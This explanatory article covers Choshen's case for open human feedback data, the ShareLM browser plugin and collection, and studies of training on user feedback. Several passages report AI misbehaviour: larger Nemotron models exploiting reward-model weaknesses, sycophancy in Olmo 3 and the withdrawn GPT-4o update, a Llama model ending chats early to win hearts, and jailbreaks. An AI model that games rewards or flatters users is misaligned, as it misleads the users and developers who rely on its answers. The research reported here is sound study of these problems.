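# Leshem Choshen's case for open human feedback data and the ShareLM project

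## Why does Choshen want human feedback data to be open?

Leshem Choshen is a computer scientist who studies large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He and his co-authors, including Shachar Don-Yehiya and Omri Abend of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue that people's conversations with these models, and their judgements of the answers, should go into public datasets that any developer or researcher can use. The companies that run the chatbots now hold most of these records. The group has also built ShareLM, a browser extension that lets users donate their chats.

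Choshen earned his doctorate at the Hebrew University, worked at IBM Research and moved to MIT as a postdoctoral fellow in 2023. Much of his research is on model merging, which combines the weights (the learned numbers) of separately trained models into one. His profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, lists "collaboratively improving pretraining" among his interests. The Weizmann Institute's *Open-source language models* (December 2025) announced that he would join the institute as a principal investigator in September 2026.

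### How a chat becomes training data

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get limescale out of a kettle. The text of the exchange is conversation data. It shows what people want from a model, in their own words, but not always whether the answer was good. If the site offers two answers, the person might choose a short instruction to boil water with vinegar and rinse over six paragraphs on water chemistry. A record of the question, both answers and the choice is preference data. Human feedback is a broader term for any signal from a person about how good an answer was, such as a rating, a choice, an edit, or a remark like "that's wrong".

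Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these choices into a change in the model. Developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people will choose. It gives each answer a score, r, and in the traditional version (the Bradley–Terry model) the gap between two scores sets the predicted probability of a choice:

P(person prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

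If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, it gives B only a 27% chance of being preferred. The person chose B, so training raises B's score relative to A's. After many thousands of these corrections, the reward model can score answers that nobody has rated. The chatbot then answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls RLHF the dominant method of tuning models on human preferences. A popular related method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs.

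### The arguments for opening the data

"The Future of Open Human Feedback" is the group's joint statement on the subject. It first appeared in August 2024, according to its Hugging Face record, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2025. Don-Yehiya is the first author and Choshen the last. Choshen's *Curriculum Vitae* describes the paper as "Led by me", with 20 authors from 15 affiliations. The paper's text was not available for this account, so the arguments below come from the group's other papers and Choshen's public remarks.

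Choshen's first reason is unequal access. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin*, write that for-profit companies collect users' conversations and train on them, while the open-source and research community falls far behind. The claim about companies is well documented. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025, and found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You*, reports the same default at every major provider. At two or more of them, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrides the user's opt-out for the whole conversation, so the provider can train on it.

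Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, mostly lack this supply because other people run the models on their own machines and websites, and the conversations stay there. Access depends on owning a popular service, though, not on keeping the weights closed. Meta has released open weights and still gets chats because it also runs a consumer chatbot. The gap in access is real, and this argument bears more directly than the others on whether the open community needs data of its own. The size of the handicap is much less clear, since privacy policies show only what companies allow themselves to do, not how much their models improve as a result.

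Some public chat datasets contain a million conversations or more, but the ShareLM paper objects that their makers mostly treat them as finished, although preferences differ between people and change over time. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) adds that models keep improving, so the data that developers use to align them should change too. This seems plausible, but newer data are not automatically better. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model with public training data, reports that its developers first tried to modernise their older preference data by having better models write the answers. This brought no improvement, but widening the gap in quality between the preferred and rejected answers did. However, that experiment updated the answers, and Choshen's group is at least as concerned with what people ask and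 what they have come to expect. Only people talking to current models can supply an up-to-date record of that. An open project has to organise the collection of this record, which a company with a chatbot gets as a by-product.

Cost is another reason. Preference data usually come from annotators who rank or score answers, which Don-Yehiya and her co-authors consider too costly to scale. They also think this method draws on too few kinds of people. In the ShareLM paper, they observe that training data usually come from English speakers in narrow communities, and that ordinary users cannot join most collection efforts. PRISM, a 2024 dataset listed in the paper, is a counterexample. It gathered conversations and preferences from people born in 75 countries and living in 38, who talked with 21 models. A well-planned collection can therefore include many kinds of people, and there is no strong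 reason to expect volunteers who install a browser extension to be more representative. The cost argument is stronger. It favours any cheap source of feedback, open or not, but an open dataset also has to be paid for only once.

Ownership is a different kind of argument because it does not depend on whether the data improve any model. ShareLM's designers started from the principle that users own their data and that the extension only helps them share it under an open licence. On this view, a person who has already given a chat to a company, perhaps unknowingly, should be able to give it to everyone else. King and colleagues lend this view some support, since they found that some developers offer no way to opt out of training. But owners may also refuse to share, so ownership supports a right to contribute without showing that open developers need the contributions. The user's ownership is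 also incomplete, because the user writes only half of a chat and the model's half may come with conditions. On the project's web page, *ShareLM*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend promise only the most permissive terms that the model allows.

Choshen's own stated motive is more political. In the Weizmann interview, he worries that if one technology does everything, whoever controls it will have immense power and use it for their own interests. He says Google used to point people to information it did not control, whereas a chatbot gives a single answer, and "by slightly skewing the answer, you can influence people's opinions." He therefore favors "shared ownership, shared creation", which he compares to open-source software.

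Feedback data are relevant here because RLHF is one way that people's preferences enter a model, and it matters whose preferences they are. Coyne points out that annotators sometimes apply the system designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. Publishing such data would let outsiders inspect those preferences but wouldn't give users any say over them. Users share in creating a model only if their own preferences help shape it. Even then, feedback is one ingredient among several, and a company that already dominates the market can download an open dataset like anyone else. Choshen's remarks make a good case for having several independent developers of capable models, but a weaker one for open feedback data in particular, unless those developers would otherwise have to rely on judgements from the companies he worries about.

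### Can programs or other models do the judging?

The main dispute is whether open developers need users' chats. They could do without them if they had a cheaper way to tell good answers from bad ones, and in the past two years they have relied heavily on two substitutes: tasks with checkable answers and ratings made by models.

In mathematics and programming, a short program can often score a model's answer by comparing it with a known solution or by running tests on the code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends such checks where possible. They are nearly free, return the same score every time, and have fewer loopholes for a model to exploit than a learned reward model does. Training on checkable tasks, or on tasks that a model grades against a list of criteria, is now a standard stage of development. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron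 3.5 Super* (2026) reports that training NVIDIA's open model on a single set of software tasks raised its score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a software engineering test, from 86.9% to 92.1%. The reward did not depend on chatbot users' opinions, but people still did a good deal of the work, since experts at the data company Surge AI had built the tasks.

No program can establish that the three-line answer to the kettle question is more helpful than the six-paragraph one, and according to the guide, open-ended helpfulness is mostly beyond the reach of such checks. The developers of STEP3-VL-10B, a model for text and images, therefore used strict checks as rewards where a true answer exists and learned models of preference where none does, according to the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026). Lists of criteria (rubrics) make somewhat more answers checkable. A developer breaks "a good answer" into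 explicit points, and a model grades each one. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), this method depends strongly on the quality of the grader.

Ratings by models are the more serious challenge to Choshen's case because they also cover open-ended questions. Olmo 3 is the best example. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's preference data consists of 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, 10,000 pairs from synthetic multi-turn conversations, and 125,000 pairs that involved no judging. In the pairs without judging, a large model (Qwen3-32B) wrote the preferred answer and a very small one (Qwen3-0.6B) wrote the rejected answer, on the assumption that the large model would usually do better.

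This crude rule works surprisingly well. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which introduced it, the rule gave results comparable to preference labels from GPT-4o on all but one benchmark. Applied to an older Olmo model, it matched an existing preference dataset that took far stronger models to build. If a rule that ignores the content of the answers can do this, millions of human votes may be unnecessary.

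However, *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that pairs made in this way underperformed on a one-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, and that other choices of large and small model did no better. Models that act as judges are also biased. Don-Yehiya and her co-authors cite work in which such models favoured longer answers regardless of quality, which in the kettle example would mean choosing the chemistry lecture. A 2023 estimate put GPT-4's agreement with human annotators at around 65%, though this is less bad than it sounds because people also disagree with one another.

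The sycophancy result is more worrying. After the preference stage, the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was more than twice as likely to be sycophantic, agreeing with a user's view for the sake of agreeing, and this persisted through later training on checkable tasks. Pairs from the size rule produced more sycophancy than pairs judged by GPT. The experiment had no comparison with human votes, and people may well reward flattery too. Still, the model became more sycophantic though nobody had asked for it and the data looked neutral. The result also strengthens Choshen's point about control, because the preferences in Olmo 3 came from models made by Alibaba and OpenAI. A developer who avoids collecting human feedback in this way relies on those companies' judgement instead.

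### How far open models still rely on people

NVIDIA's Nemotron models, which the company releases openly along with much of their training data, are the best evidence that human preferences still matter. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a large model to act as judge, mainly using HelpSteer3, its own open collection of human preferences, and votes that the comparison site LMArena had collected from visitors and published. NVIDIA used only the LMArena votes whose terms allowed commercial use.

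The judge reads a conversation and two candidate answers, reasons about them, then scores each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). In training, it loses one point for each point its numbers differ from the recorded ones, and ten points for a badly formatted reply. If the recorded values for the kettle question are 2 for A, 4 for B and 5 for the ranking, a judge that answers 3, 4 and 4 is off by one on A and by one on the ranking, so its reward is −2, compared with 0 for a perfect reply.

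Once trained, the judge can rate any number of new answers. Nemotron 3 Nano wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the judge compared each answer with the next one, and the last with the first. This took 16 comparisons per prompt, whereas comparing every pair would have taken 120. A fixed set of human votes thus shaped a very large number of automatic ratings, so a model's ratings may be an indirect form of human feedback.

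NVIDIA used the same collection again for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). This is very direct evidence that open feedback is useful, because strangers voted on a public website, the site released the votes, and more than one open model was trained on them.

The demand also does not seem to fade as models improve. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA reports that larger and more capable models increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model to earn high scores for answers that do not deserve them. The company responded with a bigger judge and more training data, and ran several rounds of RLHF, looking for weak spots after each. More training data need not mean more human votes, but NVIDIA's experience suggests that developers cannot keep relying on an old dataset and a small reward model.

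*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes NVIDIA's most recent release, in which the larger model, Super, still went through RLHF but the smaller model, Lightning, did not. In its final training, Super learned from several specialist models. The one trained with RLHF guided 20% of the prompts in the first stage and 30% in the second, which was aimed partly at chat quality. Lightning learned only from worked examples and checkable rewards.

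So an open developer can release a competent model without collecting any new human preferences, and judging by Olmo 3 and Lightning, some will. It is harder to find out whether people like the model without asking them. NVIDIA's internal chat test measures its models against answers taken from human comparisons, and the company also reports Super's rating on LMArena, which comes from visitors' votes. A company of NVIDIA's size can buy human judgements when it needs them, but a university group mostly has to rely on judgements others have published or on ratings from a commercial model.

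## How does ShareLM collect and publish conversations?

ShareLM is an attempt to increase the number of published conversations available to such groups. The name refers to both a Chrome extension (the plugin) and a dataset (the ShareLM collection). Most of the chats in the collection came from other people's projects. Don-Yehiya and colleagues put those datasets into one format and add the chats collected by the plugin. The plugin was available by October 2023. The first version of their paper followed in August 2024, and the final version appeared in July 2025 among the system demonstrations of the Association for Computational Linguistics conference in Vienna.

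### From a browser tab to a public dataset

The ShareLM plugin can record a user's conversations with open models on public demo pages. Before it records anything, the user has to accept terms that limit its use to adults and warn that the content of shared chats will become public. The plugin then assigns the user a random ID. It doesn't require an account or login, because the designers wanted to avoid needless complications.

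The plugin finds the user's messages and the model's answers by looking for particular elements in the page's code, so it must be adapted to each kind of chat page. The version described in the paper supports Gradio and ChatUI, two ready-made interfaces that many model demos use. They are common on Hugging Face and on Chatbot Arena, the comparison site later renamed LMArena. On a supported page, the plugin's icon turns green and a thin banner across the top tells the user that recording is on. The user can pause recording with a button on the banner, for instance before pasting in a letter that contains an address.

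During a chat, the plugin periodically reads the page and copies the user's messages, the model's replies and any ratings. It checks whether the messages continue the previous conversation or begin a new one. For a new conversation, it assigns an ID and records the time and the page's address, which is later used to identify the model. According to the terms, the plugin does not collect the user's IP address, local time or browser type.

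The chat stays on the user's own computer for the next 24 hours. A popup window lists the past day's conversations, and the user can read each one in full and delete it. Deleted conversations never leave the computer. The user can also press "Publish Now" to upload everything on the list immediately. Otherwise, the plugin uploads the chat when the 24 hours are over.

A script on the group's server then removes names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details. This happens after the upload, so the group receives the original text, and only the user can keep a detail from leaving the computer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe the script as an extra line of protection and warn against assuming that shared text is fully anonymous. They periodically release an updated dataset after checking it by hand, a step they plan to automate.

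A user can use a contact form to request removal of a published chat, giving the random ID as proof of ownership, but by then someone has very likely saved an older copy of the dataset. Uninstalling the plugin stops further collection but does not remove earlier contributions.

### Ratings and personal details

Users can rate a whole conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in the popup. On ChatUI pages they can also rate each answer as it appears, which is less work than going back over the conversation and gives more information. For example, if the model first recommends scrubbing a kettle with steel wool and only later suggests vinegar, a thumbs-up for the whole chat does not show that the first answer was bad. Neither kind of rating compares two answers to the same question, so the ratings do not fit directly into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both are optional, and many chats presumably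 arrive with no rating.

Users can also choose to fill in a separate form with their age, country and gender. Researchers can use the answers to see which groups are missing, at least among those who fill it in, but the form cannot bring in groups who do not use the plugin.

The random ID lets researchers group one person's chats, and the designers hope to use it to study how models could adapt to individuals. This is harder with WildChat, a large public set of ChatGPT conversations that identifies users only by a scrambled IP address, a country and a state. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, used these fields to link WildChat conversations and treats the results for individual users with caution. An ID tied to one installation of the plugin should be more dependable, but if one chat reveals who the person is, the ID could connect them to their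 other chats.

### Recording by default

Don-Yehiya and colleagues built the plugin on five principles: it should require no extra effort, let users own their data, let them manage it themselves, meet established privacy standards, and be open to every model. Minimal effort and user control are the hardest to reconcile. Asking permission before every chat would give the clearest consent but tire people, while recording without any sign would be effortless but people would forget it was happening. The plugin therefore records by default, displays a visible but unobtrusive banner, and gives users a day to change their minds.

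This seems the right choice for the data, because people who have to press a button will tend to share the chats they find funny or impressive, and would probably never share the kettle question. It is weaker as a form of consent. The user may have agreed months ago and can easily stop noticing a thin strip at the top of a familiar page. The delay protects only those who go back and look at their chats. In the group's own user study, where the researchers had asked participants to try out the plugin, half said they had used the popup to rate or delete chats.

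The other principles have a price as well:

- Ownership by users leaves the dataset without one simple licence, because the models' terms differ.
- Control over deletion lets people withhold whatever is private. They should be able to, but the dataset probably ends up short of the personal matters that people discuss with chatbots.
- The absence of accounts protects privacy, but the group cannot check the age or country that a contributor enters.
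- Openness to every model is a good reason to build a browser extension instead of another chat site, but each new interface then needs its own code.

The designers say adding an interface is easy. They have had some outside help, including from Ben Burtenshaw, who contributed the ratings of single answers.

In the user study, ten people installed and tried the plugin. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated installation 4.8 on average, with nine of the ten giving it a 5. First use and the interface each averaged 4.7, and one participant complained that the plugin was slow to refresh. These are good scores, but they come from a very small group and measure ease of use, not whether anyone would leave the plugin running for months.

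Participants rated their day-to-day use of open models at 2.7 on average, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (all the time). The plugin deliberately recorded only open models at that point, so it would have missed much of what even these people did with chatbots. The designers acknowledged that they were losing a lot of data. In an October 2023 review on the plugin's store page, Choshen had said he hoped for ChatGPT support because it "will boost our community tenfold".

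The restriction has since loosened. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), an experiment on long conversations, selected ShareLM chats by the web addresses of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, so the data now include conversations with closed models. The plugin's description used to refer to "open large language models", but the March 2026 text in Chromeboard's directory entry for the extension, *Sharelm Share Your Chat C*, omits the word "open".

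### What is in the collection?

The ShareLM paper reports over 2.3 million conversations with more than 40 models. Every record uses the same format, with an ID, the text and the name of the source dataset, plus, where available, the model, an anonymised user ID, the time, user details such as location, and conversation details such as language or feedback. A researcher who wants all the Portuguese chats can therefore search the whole collection with one program. However, many of the fields depend on what the original collectors recorded, so some information is missing.

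A few sources supply nearly all of ShareLM's conversations. WildChat accounts for over one million. HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, contains people's conversations with one of the company's models and their preferences between its answers. According to *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), HH-RLHF has 338,704 conversations from only 143 people. Chatbot Arena has released a set of 33,000 conversations with visitors' votes and a set of one million without them. The ShareLM paper does not specify which set it includes, but only the larger one is consistent with ShareLM's total. Together with WildChat and HH-RLHF, that set comes to about 2.34 million conversations, so other sources, including the plugin, can account for only a small share.

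If this is right, most of the collection is conversations without explicit human feedback. The million Arena chats have no votes attached, and WildChat consists of transcripts with times and approximate locations. Anyone who wants to know what people thought of these answers has to infer it from the conversations.

The smaller sources include PRISM and the conversations behind a 2019 chatbot designed to keep learning after its release. The group wanted realistic interactions between a person and a model, so it left out conversations between two people or two models, as well as exchanges between people and models that are not conversations. This rule excluded OpenAssistant, in which volunteers also wrote the assistant's side. OpenAssistant has 66,497 conversations in 35 languages, with human preferences, so the collection lost some of the diversity and feedback that the group is looking for.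 The exclusion is still defensible, since people may well write differently to a machine. It is less clear why the collection includes dialogues from bAbI, a 2015 set of what its makers called "toy tasks".

The datasets in the collection share one format but not one licence. Don-Yehiya and colleagues take no responsibility for data they did not collect, and ask users to check the terms of each source. They describe WildChat and the Arena data as gated, which means people must accept the original owners' conditions before downloading. A later WildChat release, with 4.8 million conversations, has an open licence that mainly requires attribution. But LMSYS, which ran Chatbot Arena, forbids anyone who downloads its million conversations to pass them on, and may demand at any time that they delete every copy. That would leave over 40% of the collection available to people who accept the conditions,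 but not open in the sense that ShareLM's designers intend for the plugin's own chats.

### Other ways to collect chats

The plugin's closest predecessor was ShareGPT, a browser extension that Steven Tey and Dom Eccleston launched in December 2022. It added a button that turned a ChatGPT conversation into a public link. According to *New ShareGPT Tool Turns ChatGPT Conversations into Sharable Links* (2022), people used it more than 4,500 times in the first few days. ShareGPT eventually collected over 400,000 conversations. Its users did not have to care about open data, because the extension gave them an easy way to show their chats to friends.

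About 90,000 of these chats became a public dataset, apparently without the users being asked. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K* attributes the data to scraping through ShareGPT's programming interface, allegedly by an anonymous user of the forum 4chan. According to copies of the extension's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the developers disabled the function for reading conversations, citing excess traffic, and had stopped maintaining the extension by 2024. ShareLM asks users for permission to publish their chats as a dataset, but it offers them much less in return. Its designers planned to show people how many conversations they had contributed, whereas ShareGPT gave them a link that thousands of strangers might open.

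Chats that people choose to show others have been good training data, though they may be a poor record of ordinary use. Vicuna, a well-known early open chatbot, was trained on ShareGPT's conversations. Zheng and colleagues compared it with a model of the same size that they trained on 45,000 Arena conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Arena visitors, like ShareLM's users, accept the terms once and do not choose which chats to share. The Arena-trained model scored 6.03 on MT-Bench, a test of chat ability, against 6.17 for Vicuna, although it was trained on less than a tenth as much text. The researchers concluded that the two sets of prompts were of similar quality. This result suggests that recording chats by default has little effect on their value as training data.

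The same experiment is also relevant to ShareLM's original focus on open models. Zheng and colleagues trained a version on 39,000 conversations with open models, chosen by users' votes. It scored 5.86, which they attributed to the weaker answers of those models. But this version also had only a little over half as much training text, which may partly explain the score, and open models have become much better since 2023.

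Collective Cognition, another site for sharing ChatGPT conversations, published three small datasets in September and October 2023, with 156, 200 and 200 entries. A model trained on just 100 of its chats did well on a test of common misconceptions, according to Hugging Face's *Collective Cognition v1*. The site is no longer active. Like ShareGPT, it was limited to ChatGPT and required users to act each time they wanted to share a conversation.

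Chatbot Arena motivated people to contribute conversations by giving them free access to models. Visitors did not have to register, but they had to accept terms that allowed the operators to release their conversations. Between April and August 2023, the site collected a million conversations with 25 models from about 210,000 IP addresses. Running the site took dozens of expensive processors, which few university groups could afford to run. Nearly half the conversations were with a single version of Vicuna, largely because the operators had made Vicuna the site's default.

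Free services also attract traffic that isn't ordinary conversation. Zheng and colleagues found groups of nearly identical prompts that scripts may have submitted. WildChat, which offered free use of GPT models in exchange for users' data, has a similar problem. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* reports huge spikes in daily conversations late in the period and treats much of this activity as non-conversational. The plugin should collect less of this traffic, because it doesn't provide free access to a model and its users share chats they were having anyway. It also gives them a day to delete a conversation before it leaves their computer, which none of these platforms offered.

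Don-Yehiya and colleagues recognise that whoever serves a model can collect conversations on a larger scale, because users then have nothing to install. The collection's two largest parts appear to come from free chat services, which supports this. The plugin has the advantage that it doesn't depend on any one service's cooperation and can keep collecting when users switch models. But many people have to install it to produce a sizeable dataset, and its designers wrote that the number of users was "still not large".

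## Can everyday conversations improve open models?

Most chats in the ShareLM collection have no ratings, so any feedback in them has to come from what users say in the conversation. In their 2024 study of naturally occurring feedback, revised in March 2025, Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted instances of such feedback, extracted them automatically and trained models on them.

### What users say without being asked

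The study sorts feedback into five categories. Suppose a chatbot has answered the kettle question with an essay on water chemistry. The user might then:

- repeat or rephrase the request ("How do I clean the inside of a kettle?");
- point out the error and correct it ("No, I wanted instructions, not the chemistry");
- point out the error without correcting it ("That's not what I asked");
- ask for clarification, meaning something the answer should have included ("So do I use vinegar?");
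- give positive feedback ("Thanks, that's great").

One of the researchers read the first 300 chats in LMSYS-Chat-1M that had more than one user message. Excluding non-English and offensive chats left 223, of which 77 contained a total of 101 pieces of feedback. Rephrased requests (37) and requests for clarification (24) were the most common. Users corrected the model 18 times, pointed out an error without correcting it 13 times, and praised the model 9 times. A second annotator read part of the sample. The two annotators' agreement on whether a message contained feedback had a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). When both found feedback, they chose the same category 79% of the time.

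About a third of these chats contained feedback. But only a third of the million chats in the dataset have a second user message, so roughly one chat in nine overall contains feedback.

Other counts vary with the definition of feedback. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o classify the user messages in WildChat. It labelled 26.5% of them as new attempts at a request with some feedback, a category that includes just adding detail. *WildReward* (2026) looked for explicit feedback in 10,000 follow-up messages from the same dataset and found that 17% were negative and about 82% neutral. Both studies found very little praise, which is understandable, since a complaint is more likely than thanks to get the user a better answer.

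### Finding the feedback automatically

A million chats are too many to read by hand, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the five definitions to Mixtral, an open model, and asked it to quote any feedback and name its category. A script then discarded quotations that did not appear in the user's messages. On the hand-read chats, Mixtral marked 134 passages, and 58 of them matched the human annotation. Its precision (the share of marked passages that were right) was 0.43, and its recall (the share of real feedback it found) was 0.58. Only 38 of those 58 passages had the right category, which lowers precision to 0.28.

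The definitions were essential. When the researchers removed them and asked the model only for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, it marked 693 passages, none of which matched.

The method produced 173,859 examples when run on all 334,319 multi-turn chats. If its precision was the same throughout, only about 75,000 are correct, and about 49,000 of those also have the right category. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that many of the false positives are debatable and still carry a relevant signal. In one chat, a user asked how the model worked and then whether they could make it on their own computer. Mixtral labeled the second question a request for clarification, while the human annotator considered it a new question. The argument is reasonable for cases like this one, but how much such errors matter depends on what happens in training.

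### Does training on it help?

In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned three models on only positive examples, 8,448 in total, so that the models would imitate answers that users had liked. Two were small Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, and the third was Mistral 7B. A human judge then compared 100 answers from each trained model with answers from its original version, without knowing which was which. The judge preferred the trained models in 69%, 81.5% and 77% of comparisons. With 100 comparisons per model, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points.

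The original versions were easy to beat because their developers had trained them to continue text, not to chat. Almost any set of decent conversations should therefore have made them better at answering questions. To control for this, the researchers trained a copy of the model on the same number of randomly chosen chats, though only for Mistral 7B and only with automatic judges. This copy beat the original in 64%, 68% and 75% of comparisons, depending on the judge, while the model trained on praised answers won 70%, 72% and 78%. Choosing chats by their feedback therefore added three to six percentage points, and most of the improvement came from training on chats of any kind.

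To train on the complaints as well, the researchers used KTO, a method that needs only single answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs. They took the bad answers from the two categories in which users point out an error. The win rates rose again, to 74%, 75% and 79%. Neither experiment used rephrased requests or requests for clarification, the two largest categories, so most of the extracted dataset remains untested as training data.

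Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tried KTO on two models, using praised and criticised answers from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Mistral 7B again improved. Vicuna 7B, which already had chat training, hardly changed on MT-Bench (from 6.09 to at most 6.15). On WildBench, a harder test made from real users' requests, its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with the LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat. One would expect this if the method mainly teaches a model to chat.

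Another problem is that most of the answers come from 2023 models. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the much newer Qwen3-4B on the answers in a selection of WildChat conversations. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, fell from 37.9 to 18.9. They used all the answers, including ones that users had disliked, so training only on praised answers might do less damage. Still, a current model probably has little to gain from imitating GPT-3.5. The users' messages should stay useful for longer.

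### Learning from the complaint itself

Later experiments therefore use what the user said to improve the answer. Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, kept the user messages from WildChat and had Llama 3.1 8B write new replies. Where a user had complained or asked for changes, Llama revised its answer to address the feedback. The original and revised answers then formed a preference pair for DPO. In the kettle example, the short instructions would be the preferred answer and the chemistry essay the rejected one.

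They also ran the same procedure without showing Llama the complaint or its first answer. Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, both with and without seeing the complaint, and then trained Vicuna on those answers. The table shows these results alongside the random-chat control. The starting value in its first row is 50% because a model would tie with itself.

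| Experiment and test | Before training | Trained without the feedback | Trained with the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues: wins against original Mistral 7B, judged by GPT-4 | 50% | 75% | 78% |
| Jin and colleagues: wins against ChatGPT's answers in WildChat, judged by o3 | 32.5% | 46.3% | 52.0% |
| Jin and colleagues: AlpacaEval 2.0 | 20.9% | 34.7% | 35.2% |
| Liu and colleagues: Vicuna 7B on MT-Bench, WildChat data | 6.09 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
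| Liu and colleagues: Vicuna 7B on WildBench, WildChat data | 26.0 | 28.0 | 23.4 |

Feedback helped in four of the five rows, although it accounts for the smaller part of the gain in the first three. It lowered performance on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear and detailed, so a model that has learned to guess unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely. These results support collecting real conversations more strongly than mining them for feedback, because good answers to real requests were useful even when users' reactions played no part in them.

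Jin and colleagues used a reward model to discard rewrites that scored lower than the original. Without this filter, the gains shrank from 23.4 to 2.5 points on their own test and from 17.7 to 3.3 on standard ones, so a developer who trains on users' complaints still needs some independent check on quality. The researchers also found that training on chats from 1,268 people worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten heavy users. A project like ShareLM would therefore gain more from many occasional contributors than from a few devoted ones.

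Kleine Buening and colleagues need neither a classifier nor rewritten answers. Their method takes an old answer and computes how likely the model was to write each token (a word or part of a word). It then repeats the calculation with the user's next message added to the prompt as a hint. The training signal for each token is

A = log [ P(token | conversation, next message) / P(token | conversation) ]

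Suppose the model gave the word "calcium" in the kettle essay a probability of 0.20, and the user replied, "Just tell me what to do." If the probability drops to 0.05 once the model has seen this reply, A is log(0.25), or about −1.4, and training makes the word less likely in similar answers. If the user had changed the subject to train times, the two probabilities would be almost the same, so A would be close to zero and the model would learn almost nothing. Irrelevant messages therefore usually have little effect on training, even if nobody labels them.

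The researchers applied this to 14,000 WildChat conversations that another team had selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and improved slightly on the other main tests, including mathematics and coding. With 14,000 randomly chosen conversations, it reached 50.7, but its score in mathematics and coding fell from 14.0 to 13.4. They also tried the method on Olmo 3, the open model whose preference data came from other models. After its preference stage, the seven-billion-parameter version rose from 50.4 to 51.8. The gains are small, but they are better evidence than large gains on Pythia because these models had already had extensive chat training. They suggest that ordinary conversations contain something that current training misses.

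### When users reward the wrong answer

Users may praise a bad answer. Liu and colleagues found that requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. In the LMSYS data, many of the praised answers came from jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to do something it is supposed to refuse. The 8,448 positive examples in the earlier study come from the same dataset and may include some of these answers. *WildReward* describes the opposite error, where a model correctly refuses a sensitive request and the user complains. Refusals made up less than 3% of the answers that Liu and colleagues examined, so such complaints probably distort only a small part of the data.

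Ratings can mislead on a larger scale. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model at Meta to predict which answers would receive a heart emoji from users of the company's chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. They then trained three versions of a Llama model, giving this prediction no weight, a little weight or more weight alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight received 28% more hearts than the version with none, but its helpfulness score was 16% lower. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model also learned to close conversations early with phrases like "bye, sending love!" The version with a little weight received 9.7% more hearts and scored 4% lower on helpfulness, which its developers considered a healthy balance.

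OpenAI made a similar mistake in a released product. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User opinion also failed as a safeguard, because the people who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

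ShareLM's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are the same kind of signal, so anyone who trains on them should test separately for sycophancy. Leaving out user feedback does not prevent the problem either. Olmo 3 became more sycophantic when trained on data that contained no human votes.

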